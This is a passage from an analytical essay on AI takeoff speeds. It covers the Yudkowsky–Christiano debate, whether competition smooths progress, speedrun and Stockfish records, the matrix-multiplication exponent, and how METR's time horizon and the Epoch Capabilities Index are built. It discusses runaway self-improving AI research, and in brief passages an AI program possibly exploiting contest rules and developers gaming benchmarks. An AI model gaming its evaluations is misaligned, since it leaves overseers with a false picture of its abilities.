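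Others gave the example of horses. People bred faster horses for centuries, and someone who extended that trend in 1900 would have missed the car. Christiano replied that a method that ends up better usually starts out worse than the one it replaces. Many crude cars existed well before useful ones, and cars replaced horses slowly. Karl Benz patented a motor car in 1886, for example, but the number of horses in the United States kept rising until about the First World War.

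A critic answered that the crude cars made matters worse for anyone who had invested in horses, because the cars attracted little attention until they suddenly became good enough. Both sides are partly right. Cars overtook horses through a change in growth rate, without a large jump in level. As with missiles, only people who also followed the new technology had much warning, though they had decades of it.

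### Small changes with sudden effects

Some systems change their behaviour abruptly in response to a very small change in design. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, then after 10,000 generations only one neutron is left for every 22,000 at the start. If the average is 1.001, there are about 22,000 for every one at the start. Yudkowsky says that an almost-working reactor certainly existed before the first working one, but only about an hour before.

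AI that helps to design better AI might have a threshold like this, above which each improvement leads to larger ones and the process runs away, rather than dying out. Christiano agrees that this could happen, but expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come well before AI that is excellent at it. Research might double in speed after a year, then again after six months, then again after three. If that pattern continued, all the doublings would happen within 24 months of the start. But the early ones would be visible, and AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as productive as they were, not thousands of times more productive.

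The reactor shows a smooth trend as well as a jump. Uranium releases a few neutrons by itself, and just below the threshold each of these sets off a long chain before it dies out. When each neutron produces an average of 0.9 new ones, the average chain contains 10 neutrons. At 0.99 it contains 100, and at 0.999 it contains 1,000. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured this rise as they built the first reactor in 1942, and used it to predict how many layers of graphite and uranium they would need. The sudden start of a self-sustaining reaction therefore didn't surprise them.

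Yudkowsky is therefore right that a small step in technology can have a huge effect, and Christiano's argument doesn't rule this out. That doesn't settle whether the effect would come without warning. Fermi had a theory that gave the exact threshold and a way to measure how far he was from it. AI researchers have no such theory or measurement, although they can measure how much AI already speeds up their work.

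### The evolution of human intelligence

Yudkowsky's most frequent example was our own species. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft.

The change from chimp-like ancestors to modern humans was also quick by evolutionary standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the roughly seven million years it took with the 500 million since complex animals became common. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, is about one year. Alexander admits that this comparison is very forced.

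Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with designing technology. Their brains may have had a lot of unused potential for this, so that a few simple changes made their descendants far better at designing technology. Evolution tends to change the traits it selects for gradually, while other traits can change very fast. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. Christiano thinks AI developers won't neglect usefulness in this way.

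Yudkowsky replies that the reason for the jump matters less than the fact that it was possible. Evolution selected human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. The same brains can also build nuclear power stations, although no ancestor ever benefited from that ability. So some fairly small changes to a brain must bring a very wide range of abilities at once, and AI developers might come across one too.

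Christiano's reply weakens the analogy, and Alexander was persuaded not to give it much weight. A jump in a trait that evolution was not selecting for is weak evidence about traits that thousands of engineers are working on. But Yudkowsky's narrower claim still holds, because the single example of humans is enough to support it.

The remaining dispute is about when developers would find such a change. Christiano expects them to find it early, while their systems are still weak, because they would accept a slow and expensive system if it had general intelligence. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but pointed out that a weak general system might not stay weak for long if its developers gave it a hundred times as much computing power. Evidence from evolution can't settle this, since no species could enlarge its brain a hundredfold in a few months.

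## Does working to improve a metric make it smoother?

Christiano's replies to Yudkowsky often relied on the general claim that the more effort people aim directly at a metric, the smaller its largest jump will be relative to its trend. Effort here means money, labour and competition, together called *optimisation pressure*.

The claim that working to improve a metric makes it smoother is partly true by arithmetic. When extra effort raises the yearly gain, a jump of the same size equals fewer years of progress. Effort may also make the jumps themselves smaller.

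### How competition could remove jumps

Competition leads companies to make the improvements that existing knowledge allows. If that knowledge allowed a 30% better battery and customers would pay for it, some company would probably have built it already.

Competitors also switch to a new method as soon as it is slightly better. In the earlier example, where a new technology grows by 10% a year and an old one by 2%, each year of delay after the new one catches up adds almost four years to the jump. A company that waits twenty years to switch will lose to one that waits six months, so long delays should be rare in a competitive field.

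A large field can also split its work into many subproblems. Averaging and bottlenecks then limit how much any single breakthrough can change the total.

Early funding could make a jump smaller or larger. Investors who expect a new technology to overtake the current one have a reason to fund it while it is still worse. This can bring it into use earlier, when its lead is small or doesn't exist yet. But the money also makes it improve faster. If an entry threshold still keeps it off the metric for some years, it will arrive with a bigger lead than it would have had without the money.

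None of this works unless competitors know about the better method. Nobody can adopt or fund an idea that nobody has had.

### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind relies on a version of the claim in its plans for AI safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large jumps are rare in highly optimised domains, and counts general AI ability as such a domain because it attracts billions of dollars a year and thousands of researchers. If this is right, the company can plan for the next few generations of AI systems and correct its safety methods as it goes, without preparing for every conceivable ability at once.

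The argument starts by dividing work into subproblems. Some are *complements*, meaning that the whole needs all of them. A car with a far better engine still needs tyres that can take the speed. When researchers solve one complement, the others still limit the total. Other subproblems are *substitutes*, so a gain on one can stand in for a gain on another, and total progress is the sum of many gains. As long as these gains are partly independent, the total varies less than each gain does. Researchers also try the easiest ideas first, so insights that cause large jumps become harder to find even within a single subproblem.

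That last step seems weaker than the others, because easy ideas aren't always the most valuable. If a few ideas are both very hard and very valuable, a field could spend decades on small gains and then make an enormous one.

Shah and colleagues make an exception for new paradigms, because a sufficiently different approach could bring its own subproblems and a different rate of progress. They also don't rule out a new training technique that beats existing ones by a wide margin, though they think this unlikely. The exception for new paradigms is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because if people only recognise a new paradigm after it has caused a jump, no jump can count against the claim.

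Shah and colleagues expect general AI ability to rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. But they think it could well jump when plotted against time if AI systems take over much of the research.

### Evidence from past technologies

As evidence, Shah and colleagues cite the AI Impacts survey, which they describe as a search for extremely rapid progress on metrics that people were optimising for. That description fits only some of the metrics. It doesn't fit the greatest altitude reached by any man-made object, for example, because Grace suspects that this record depended more on changing demand for things that happened to fly high than on technology. Shah and colleagues also conclude from the survey that the base rate of jumps is low. Grace agrees that jumps are not very common, but says the survey made them look more common than she had thought.

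Comparing metrics within the survey is more informative. In the earlier counts, secondary features of products jumped far more often than metrics of main performance. Trends in the size of objects were especially jumpy, with more than five jumps each.

The *Great Eastern* suggests a reason. Its owners wanted size only as a means to profit. The ship never filled its holds, ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cables. Fierce competition over profit would have discouraged anyone from building such a ship, but nothing about ship size itself prevented a jump in size.

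This comparison is consistent with the claim but doesn't test it directly. AI Impacts sorted metrics by how close they came to a technology's purpose, not by how much work people put into them. Physicists had been looking for superconductors that worked at higher temperatures for decades when the record jumped by 58 degrees. The main-performance group also contains only six trends. In 2020 Grace listed as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into maximising them.

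Liner owners competed for decades over the speed of Atlantic crossings, and then an aeroplane beat their record by 351 years of progress. This jump is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that working on a metric makes it smoother, because the Blue Riband, the title they competed for, was for passenger ships and gave nobody a reason to work on aeroplanes. Effort aimed at one technology can make that technology's progress smooth and still leave the overall record open to a jump.

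A prize for the fastest crossing by any means might have helped smooth the trend, but probably not enough to prevent a jump. By the rough estimate given earlier, an aeroplane with enough range in 1911 would still have been about 180 years ahead of the liners. The claim therefore needs qualifying even for metrics that people care about a lot, because effort can't do much about an entry threshold if the new technology is already far ahead.

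### When effort itself jumps

A high level of effort might make progress smoother, but a sudden rise in effort can cause a jump. Economists often model research by assuming that a technology's growth rate is proportional to research effort raised to some power λ. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the growth. If λ is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work and the gain is smaller. Suppose effort suddenly becomes *k* times as large and stays there for *T* years, and that research doesn't get harder as the technology improves. The technology then makes *k*<sup>λ</sup>*T* years of ordinary progress in *T* years, so

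$$\text{size in years} = (k^{\lambda} - 1)\,T$$

A hundredfold increase for three years gives a jump of 297 years if λ is 1, and 27 years if λ is 0.5.

The original level of spending doesn't appear in this formula, but it matters in practice because a large budget is harder to multiply. A government can raise a field's annual spending a hundredfold from $5 million to $500 million, but the same increase from $10 billion would take it to $1 trillion. So fields with a lot of steady funding are less prone to surges than neglected fields that suddenly become important.

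The Manhattan Project was a surge of this kind, though the jump in explosive power also depended on the physics of nuclear energy. Judging by that year's spending, explosives were a highly optimised technology in 1945, but their progress was not smooth.

### Contests with a fixed target

Historical records rarely show how hard people worked to improve a metric. Contests are easier to study, because everyone tries to improve the same metric under the same rules. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its average error on unseen text falls to a fixed level. The record is the shortest training time. Contestants may use nearly any method, provided they use the same stream of text.

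According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, contestants set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. They cut the record time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, about a 33-fold improvement.

Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists the early records. Measured in minutes, the largest step was from 45 to 31.4, which is 31% of all the time saved so far. But later contestants had far fewer minutes left to save, so proportional changes are a fairer measure. The largest of those came in October 2024, when the time fell from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. As a share of total progress on a logarithmic scale, that is

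$$\frac{\ln(22.3/15.2)}{\ln 33} \approx 11\%$$

Even this record combined several separate changes to the model.

A large step isn't necessarily far ahead of the trend. In November 2024 a contestant cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by adopting a newly released software library. But the time had fallen from 24.9 to 7.2 minutes over the previous 37 days, and at that rate it would have reached 5.03 minutes less than two days later.

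The steps then became much smaller. After the nineteenth record, in January 2025, contestants reduced the time by another 57%, and no single record contributed more than 8%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks part of this progress into 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds.

The reason seems to be that contestants exhausted unused potential first. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) classified the source of each idea. Most of the first 20 records applied or adapted other researchers' existing methods, and only one introduced an original idea. That idea was Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, which developers of much larger models later adopted. A third of the later records introduced original ideas. Contestants also worked on many parts of the problem, focusing mainly on the model's design at first and later spending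 more time on low-level code.

Progress also became more expensive. METR estimates that each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour in the early period and about $2,500 afterwards. The cost stayed near $2,500 while the training time halved, from about three minutes to one and a half. These figures are rough. Two contestants estimated in interviews how many hours they had spent on six records, and an AI model estimated the hours for the rest. The model's estimates matched the contestants' poorly.

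Progress was less regular over calendar time than per hour of labour. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* notes that the record barely moved from January to August 2025, then improved steadily from September. The rules and incentives probably also make the steps look smaller, since contestants get credit for each new record and have little reason to save up several improvements and submit them together.

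Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has improved steadily for much longer. To isolate the effect of better software, testers have each development version play 20,000 games against the same older version on the same machine. Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 50-point lead is expected to score about 57%.

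Stockfish's best-known jump came in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. This gained very roughly 90 points, or 13% of the total. Although the approach was new, borrowed from programs that play Japanese chess, it put Stockfish less than two years ahead of its usual pace. The developers test even tiny changes over thousands of games, so they had little reason to leave a better method unused for long.

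The CIFAR-10 speedrun is a race to train, on a single chip, a program that labels small pictures with 94% accuracy. An AI system from the company Hiverge set the latest acknowledged record, cutting the time by about 23% from 2.59 seconds. That is a larger proportional improvement than any in the NanoGPT contest since January 2025, but METR doesn't consider it outstanding by CIFAR-10 standards. Someone has since claimed a time of 1.828 seconds, but the organisers haven't acknowledged it, and it's unclear whether the program exploited the rules. Fixed targets encourage such exploits, which can make a metric jump without any useful progress.

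The way these contests were chosen favours the claim. METR picked NanoGPT for its study partly because progress there was regular, and it chose its wider set of optimisation problems partly because they had seen relatively frequent discoveries. A problem with no progress for thirty years and then a single breakthrough would have been less likely to qualify.

### The matrix-multiplication exponent

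Matrix multiplication is a way of combining two grids of numbers, and computers do it very often. For two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns, the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Mathematicians have looked for methods that take about *n*<sup>ω</sup> steps, where ω is less than 3. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight with the schoolbook method, but only by seven with Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which has an exponent of 2.8074.

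By 1990 the record exponent for matrix multiplication was 2.3755, and progress then nearly stopped. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered it from 2.37287 to 2.37286. *New Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (Vassilevska Williams, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lowered it from 2.371866 to 2.371552, and by 2024 it was 2.371339. After those 34 years, one could easily have concluded that the big steps were over. In August 2026 METR saw no sign of acceleration and noted that humans had proved every improvement so far.

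In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent could be as low as 2.25. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the company credits an unnamed internal AI model. In November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a computer-checked version covers part of the result. If that proof holds, the record is final, but Kasanmascheff also reports a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best possible exponent is 2.

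Between 1990 and 2024 the exponent fell by about 0.00012 a year. The new result was about 990 years early by that trend, but only about 13 years early by the average rate since 1969, which includes the large gains of the 1970s and 1980s. The recent trend is the better comparison because nobody in 2025 expected progress at the 1970s rate.

This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim, because skilled people had worked directly on this number for more than fifty years. One possible reply is that the exponent never attracted much money, partly because the methods with the lowest exponents are useful only for impossibly large grids. Another is that a small group of specialists produced most of the recent records. An AI model may also have suddenly increased the effort, which would explain the jump but not remove it.

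OpenAI's result also fits DeepMind's exception for new paradigms. Nearly all the recent records had refined a single approach, and mathematicians had proved that even broad generalisations of it could never get below about 2.31, so reaching 2.25 required a different approach. People could have foreseen that the old approach was nearing its limit, but not that a better one was about to appear.

Steps can therefore shrink either because little further improvement is possible on the problem itself or because people have nearly exhausted one way of solving it. The NanoGPT records don't show which applies.

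The table compares the largest steps where the data allow it. The largest step in the exponent since Strassen's was Arnold Schönhage's in 1981, which lowered it from about 2.780 to 2.522.

| Metric | Total progress | Largest step | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT, all records | 33 times as fast | 1.47 times as fast | 11% |
| NanoGPT, after record 19 | 57% less time | 8% less time at most | 10% at most |
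| Stockfish, 2013–2026 | 675 Elo | roughly 90 Elo | 13% |
| Matrix exponent, 1969–2024 | 0.436 | 0.258 | 59% |
| Matrix exponent, 1969–2026 | 0.557 | 0.258 | 46% |

The largest share tends to fall as the number of steps rises, whatever the effort. With *n* equal steps, each supplies 1/*n* of the total. If step sizes vary like the waiting times between random events, the largest of *n* steps supplies on average

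$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This is about 6% for the 81 improvements in the NanoGPT contest, so the actual 11% is somewhat high. It is about 23% for the 14 or so improvements to the exponent between 1969 and 2024, far below the actual 59%. The smaller number of steps therefore explains only part of why the exponent's progress was jumpier.

### What a proper test would compare

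A proper test would use metrics selected without looking at the shape of their trends. For each one, researchers would need to know how much money and labour went into it each year and whether people were free to use any method. They could then check whether metrics that received more effort had smaller jumps than otherwise similar metrics that received less. They should count surges of effort separately from steady effort, since the two may have opposite effects, and choose the trend curves before looking at the jumps.

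Effort is hard to measure even in a contest. METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve a recent NanoGPT record, and the two best gained about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's estimated price for human labour, gains of that size would have cost $2,500 to $3,750. The agents spent most of the money on experiments, many of them probably wasteful, so spending alone would overstate their useful effort.

A smaller test using the NanoGPT records would avoid much of this problem. Most of the record-setting programs are public, so researchers could rerun them and track the best value so far on metrics that nobody in the contest was trying to improve, such as memory use or scores on a reading test. Jordan did something similar once, by scaling up a program from October 2024. The larger model cost $233 to train and matched an older model that cost $576 on a test of common-sense sentence completion.

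Doing this for every record would compare metrics with the same contestants, dates and technology, but very different amounts of direct effort. If the jumps in training time were at least as large as those in the neglected metrics, that would count against the claim. Smaller jumps in training time would support it, but only for competition within one technology, because the contest includes no equivalent of an aeroplane overtaking a liner.

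## Why do broad AI benchmark trends look smooth?

AI companies put enormous effort into raising their systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. That makes benchmarks an obvious place to look for the smoothness that the speedrun contests showed, but a single benchmark rarely gives a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon ace each new test, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable.

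Broad AI measures put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. Two of the best known are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen fairly smoothly for years, partly because of how AI developers work and partly because of how researchers build the measures.

### METR's time horizon

METR tests AI systems on software tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. To find out how long a task takes, it usually pays skilled programmers to attempt it and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. For each AI system, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success *p* to the task's length *t*:

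$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The number β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that the horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it.

The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the same curve gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about one hour.

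METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic scale against model release dates, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In the original data, from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days. METR (2026) then expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 went down and those for newer models went up. The new figure is within the old one's margin of error, but a different choice of tasks can evidently change the slope of the line.

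The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval often extends by a factor of two in each direction, and for Opus 4.6 it ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." People had been timed completing only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

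The fitted curve can also produce odd results. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public tasks in AI research.

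These errors are large in hours but small in calendar time, because with a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of two is only about four months of progress. Jumps also look smaller when measured in calendar time. Even at the slower 196-day rate, a jump of ten years, the smallest that AI Impacts calls substantial, would multiply the horizon by about 400,000. A model that could do five-hour tasks would have to be followed by one that could do tasks of a thousand working years. The lack of any such jump on METR's chart is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in the everyday sense.

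### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need human working times. It combines scores from many benchmarks by assuming that a single number, the AI system's ability θ, largely explains how well it does on all of them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *b* is the difficulty of a benchmark and *a* is how sharply scores on it rise with ability. Epoch AI finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. Systems don't all need to be tested on every benchmark, because the scores of systems tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one show how far apart the two are in difficulty, and a chain of such overlaps connects old systems to new ones. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

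METR's formula has the same form, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well AI systems do.

On the ECI, a straight line means that the odds of success on any given benchmark (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant percentage each year. This doesn't imply that AI ability grows by the same amount each year. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units the way the Celsius scale does. A small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The ranking of models is more reliable than the distances between their scores.

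Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. The rule comes from models that METR had already tested, so a close match is less surprising than it would be for new models.

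How precisely a benchmark can measure ability depends on how close the score is to 50%. If a system answers each of *N* equally hard questions correctly with probability *p*, the standard error in its ability is about

$$\frac{1}{a\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

On the same number of questions, the error in estimated ability is 3.6 times as large for a system that scores 98% as for one that scores 50%. This doesn't include the effect of choosing different benchmarks, which could be larger. Slopes are also uncertain. For example, the estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up has a wide interval.

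### Many tasks and many releases

Averaging hides uneven progress on individual tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The next model may suddenly master several of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, but each one barely affects the overall estimate.

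If METR's 228 tasks were spread evenly over the logarithm of length, from one second to 30 hours, there would be about 14 tasks for every doubling in length. Solving one more would then raise the time horizon by about 5%, or nine days of progress at the recent rate. Like other metrics that average many gains, the horizon rises most smoothly when models become able to solve different tasks at different times. A new training method that helped with most tasks at once would still cause a clear jump.

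New models also arrive very often. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts twenty models that have ranked first since GPT-4's long lead ended in early 2024, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. That is about one every six weeks. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it rises about 25% in six weeks. A single developer releasing one model a year would have to raise the horizon almost sevenfold each time to follow the same trend.

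Even a release that looks dramatic can be only slightly ahead of the trend. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Since 2023, the horizon has taken a little over four months to double, so Opus 4.6 was about ten weeks early, and the margin of error is much larger than that.

Even with frequent releases, one developer could still jump far ahead. Some people expected this in 2025, when companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct solutions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were reasonably good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached between two and four hours. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but even training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump.

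### Fixing the most common failures

A steady exponential trend could come from the order in which developers fix problems. Suppose an AI system has many kinds of failure. The most common happens on average once in every hour's worth of human work, the next once in two hours, the next once in four, and so on, for a total of two failures an hour. If developers fix the most common kind, one failure an hour remains, and the system can do tasks twice as long with the same chance of success. Fixing the next kind doubles the length again.

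More generally, let *L* be the average amount of work between failures of one kind, and suppose the kinds of failure are spread evenly over the logarithm of *L*. The number of kinds between *L* and *L* + *dL* is then *c* *dL*/*L*, where *c* is a constant. Once developers have fixed every kind with *L* less than some value *G*, the remaining failure rate is

$$\int_G^\infty \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{c}{L}\,dL = \frac{c}{G}$$

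The chance of finishing a task of length *t* without any failure is $e^{-ct/G}$, which makes the 50% time horizon

$$h = \frac{G \ln 2}{c}$$

Suppose each release fixes the *n* most common kinds that remain. There are *c* ln(*G*′/*G*) kinds between the old value *G* and the new value *G*′, so setting this equal to *n* gives

$$\frac{h'}{h} = \frac{G'}{G} = e^{n/c}$$

Every release therefore multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If releases come at regular intervals, the horizon follows a straight line on METR's chart, even though nobody planned it. Progress speeds up if developers release models more often, fix more failures each time, or find training methods that also fix failures the developers weren't working on.

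The result depends on the kinds of failure being spread evenly across frequencies. If a system had none that occurred between once in 10 hours and once in 1,000 hours, fixing the last of the more common ones would raise its horizon about a hundredfold. If many kinds of failure had similar frequencies, the horizon would plateau instead.

The model also wrongly implies that a system's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was roughly a tenth, and only about a quarter even with the hypothetical perfect scores on short tasks. Length is not the only thing that makes a task hard, since GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length. The model is best taken as an explanation of how a smooth exponential could arise without any law of AI progress behind it.

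### Training for what the tests measure

AI companies have strong reasons to work on the skills that benchmarks test. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores. If effort aimed at improving a metric smooths its trend, benchmark trends should be smoother as a result.

Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves gives some evidence on the effect of this effort. Its main results held when the researchers prepared the data in four ways, partly to keep frequent releases from making progress look faster than it is. The three metrics that had sped up since reasoning models arrived were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

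The fourth metric came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Each model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. A single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has focused heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and not on such a restricted setting.

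If that is right, targeted training made the other trends steeper but didn't make them straight. WeirdML had the straightest trend of the four and was apparently targeted the least. Its progress may still come partly from general improvements in models that other training produced.

The contrast could have other explanations, however. The WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest change in slope could easily have gone unnoticed. The limit of five attempts may also stop reasoning models from using their main advantages. Several things changed at around the same time, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each answer, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The three metrics that sped up all lean towards mathematics and programming, so they aren't three independent tests. To isolate the effect of targeting, researchers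 would need benchmarks with the same format and similar difficulty, where developers had trained for some but not others.

The faster trend may not last if it depends on rapidly rising spending. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts METR's updated doubling time at about 3.6 months, still about tenfold growth a year.

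The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's chart follows developers' priorities too closely. During 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, but the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of these were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning projects, and METR had published descriptions of them. A developer could buy training data on similar problems, or do well because it was already working on those skills. With seven tasks per doubling of the horizon, each extra success would raise it by about 10%, by the rough calculation above.

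The essay's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range. That range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have been avoiding training in that area for safety reasons. If so, that decision might have lowered the model's general score.

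The essay also suggested that METR's logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that a deliberately crude curve gave an exponential trend too. The employee attributed this to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, and to models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. The critic accepted that the choice of curve wasn't the problem, but still worried about the overlap between the tasks and developers' priorities. One of the researchers behind METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons not to read too much into the metric.

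METR also replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. This weakens the objection that everything depends on 14 tasks more than it weakens the objection about targeting, because developers also train for many of the other benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also leaves out of its main analysis the benchmarks on which human working time hardly predicted whether models would succeed. A time horizon would mean little on those benchmarks, but excluding them limits the comparison to fields where the method works.

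Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also objects to the human data, calling METR's sample of people small and biased. The effect on the trend depends on the kind of bias. If METR's testers took twice as long as ordinary experts on every task, all horizons would be double what they should be, but the doubling time would be correct. If they were unusually slow only on the longest tasks, recent progress would look faster than it was.

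### Tests just beyond current systems

Benchmark makers usually choose tasks that the best current systems can't yet do, because a test that all systems pass or all fail can't rank them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to compare models of very different ability on one benchmark. This choice of tasks also means that a benchmark's scores typically start near zero, climb quickly and then level off at *saturation*, when the best systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

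FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went from launch to reported saturation in 14 months. At its launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

Scores can follow this S-shape even if ability grows at a constant rate. In the ECI's formula, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, but a score can't go above 100%. The odds of success on FrontierMath rose roughly 770-fold, from about 1:19 to 41:1. If the odds had grown by a steady 61% or so a month, the scores would have been as follows. Only the first and last rows are real results.

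| Months after launch | Score | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 3.5 | 22% | 17 points |
| 7 | 59% | 38 points |
| 10.5 | 89% | 29 points |
| 14 | 98% | 9 points |

Ability grew at the same rate throughout this calculation. But a straight line through the first two scores gives 38% after seven months, so the actual score of 59% might look like a jump, and the last two scores alone might look like a slowdown. The logistic scale removes both illusions, which is another reason the ECI looks smoother than the benchmarks that go into it.

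At the top of the curve, a single question can matter a lot. On a 50-question test, a system with 48 correct answers has 24 to 1 odds of answering a question correctly, and one with 49 has odds of 49 to 1. If a system answers every question correctly, the test can't put an upper limit on its ability.

This ceiling can also hide a jump. In early 2026 METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and in May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that could do 1,000-hour tasks would have looked much the same as one that could do 100-hour tasks. The record would have risen only as far as the suite could measure, and the rest of the jump would not have shown up until somebody built harder tests.

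METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling every 3.6 months would give about 46 hours by September, which is close to a working week, so the old ceiling doesn't seem to have hidden a large jump. The comparison is rough because the two suites contain different tasks.

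The update also included work that a computer can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Older benchmarks largely lack tasks like these, so there is no long trend for them yet.

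## Why do single AI abilities sometimes appear suddenly?

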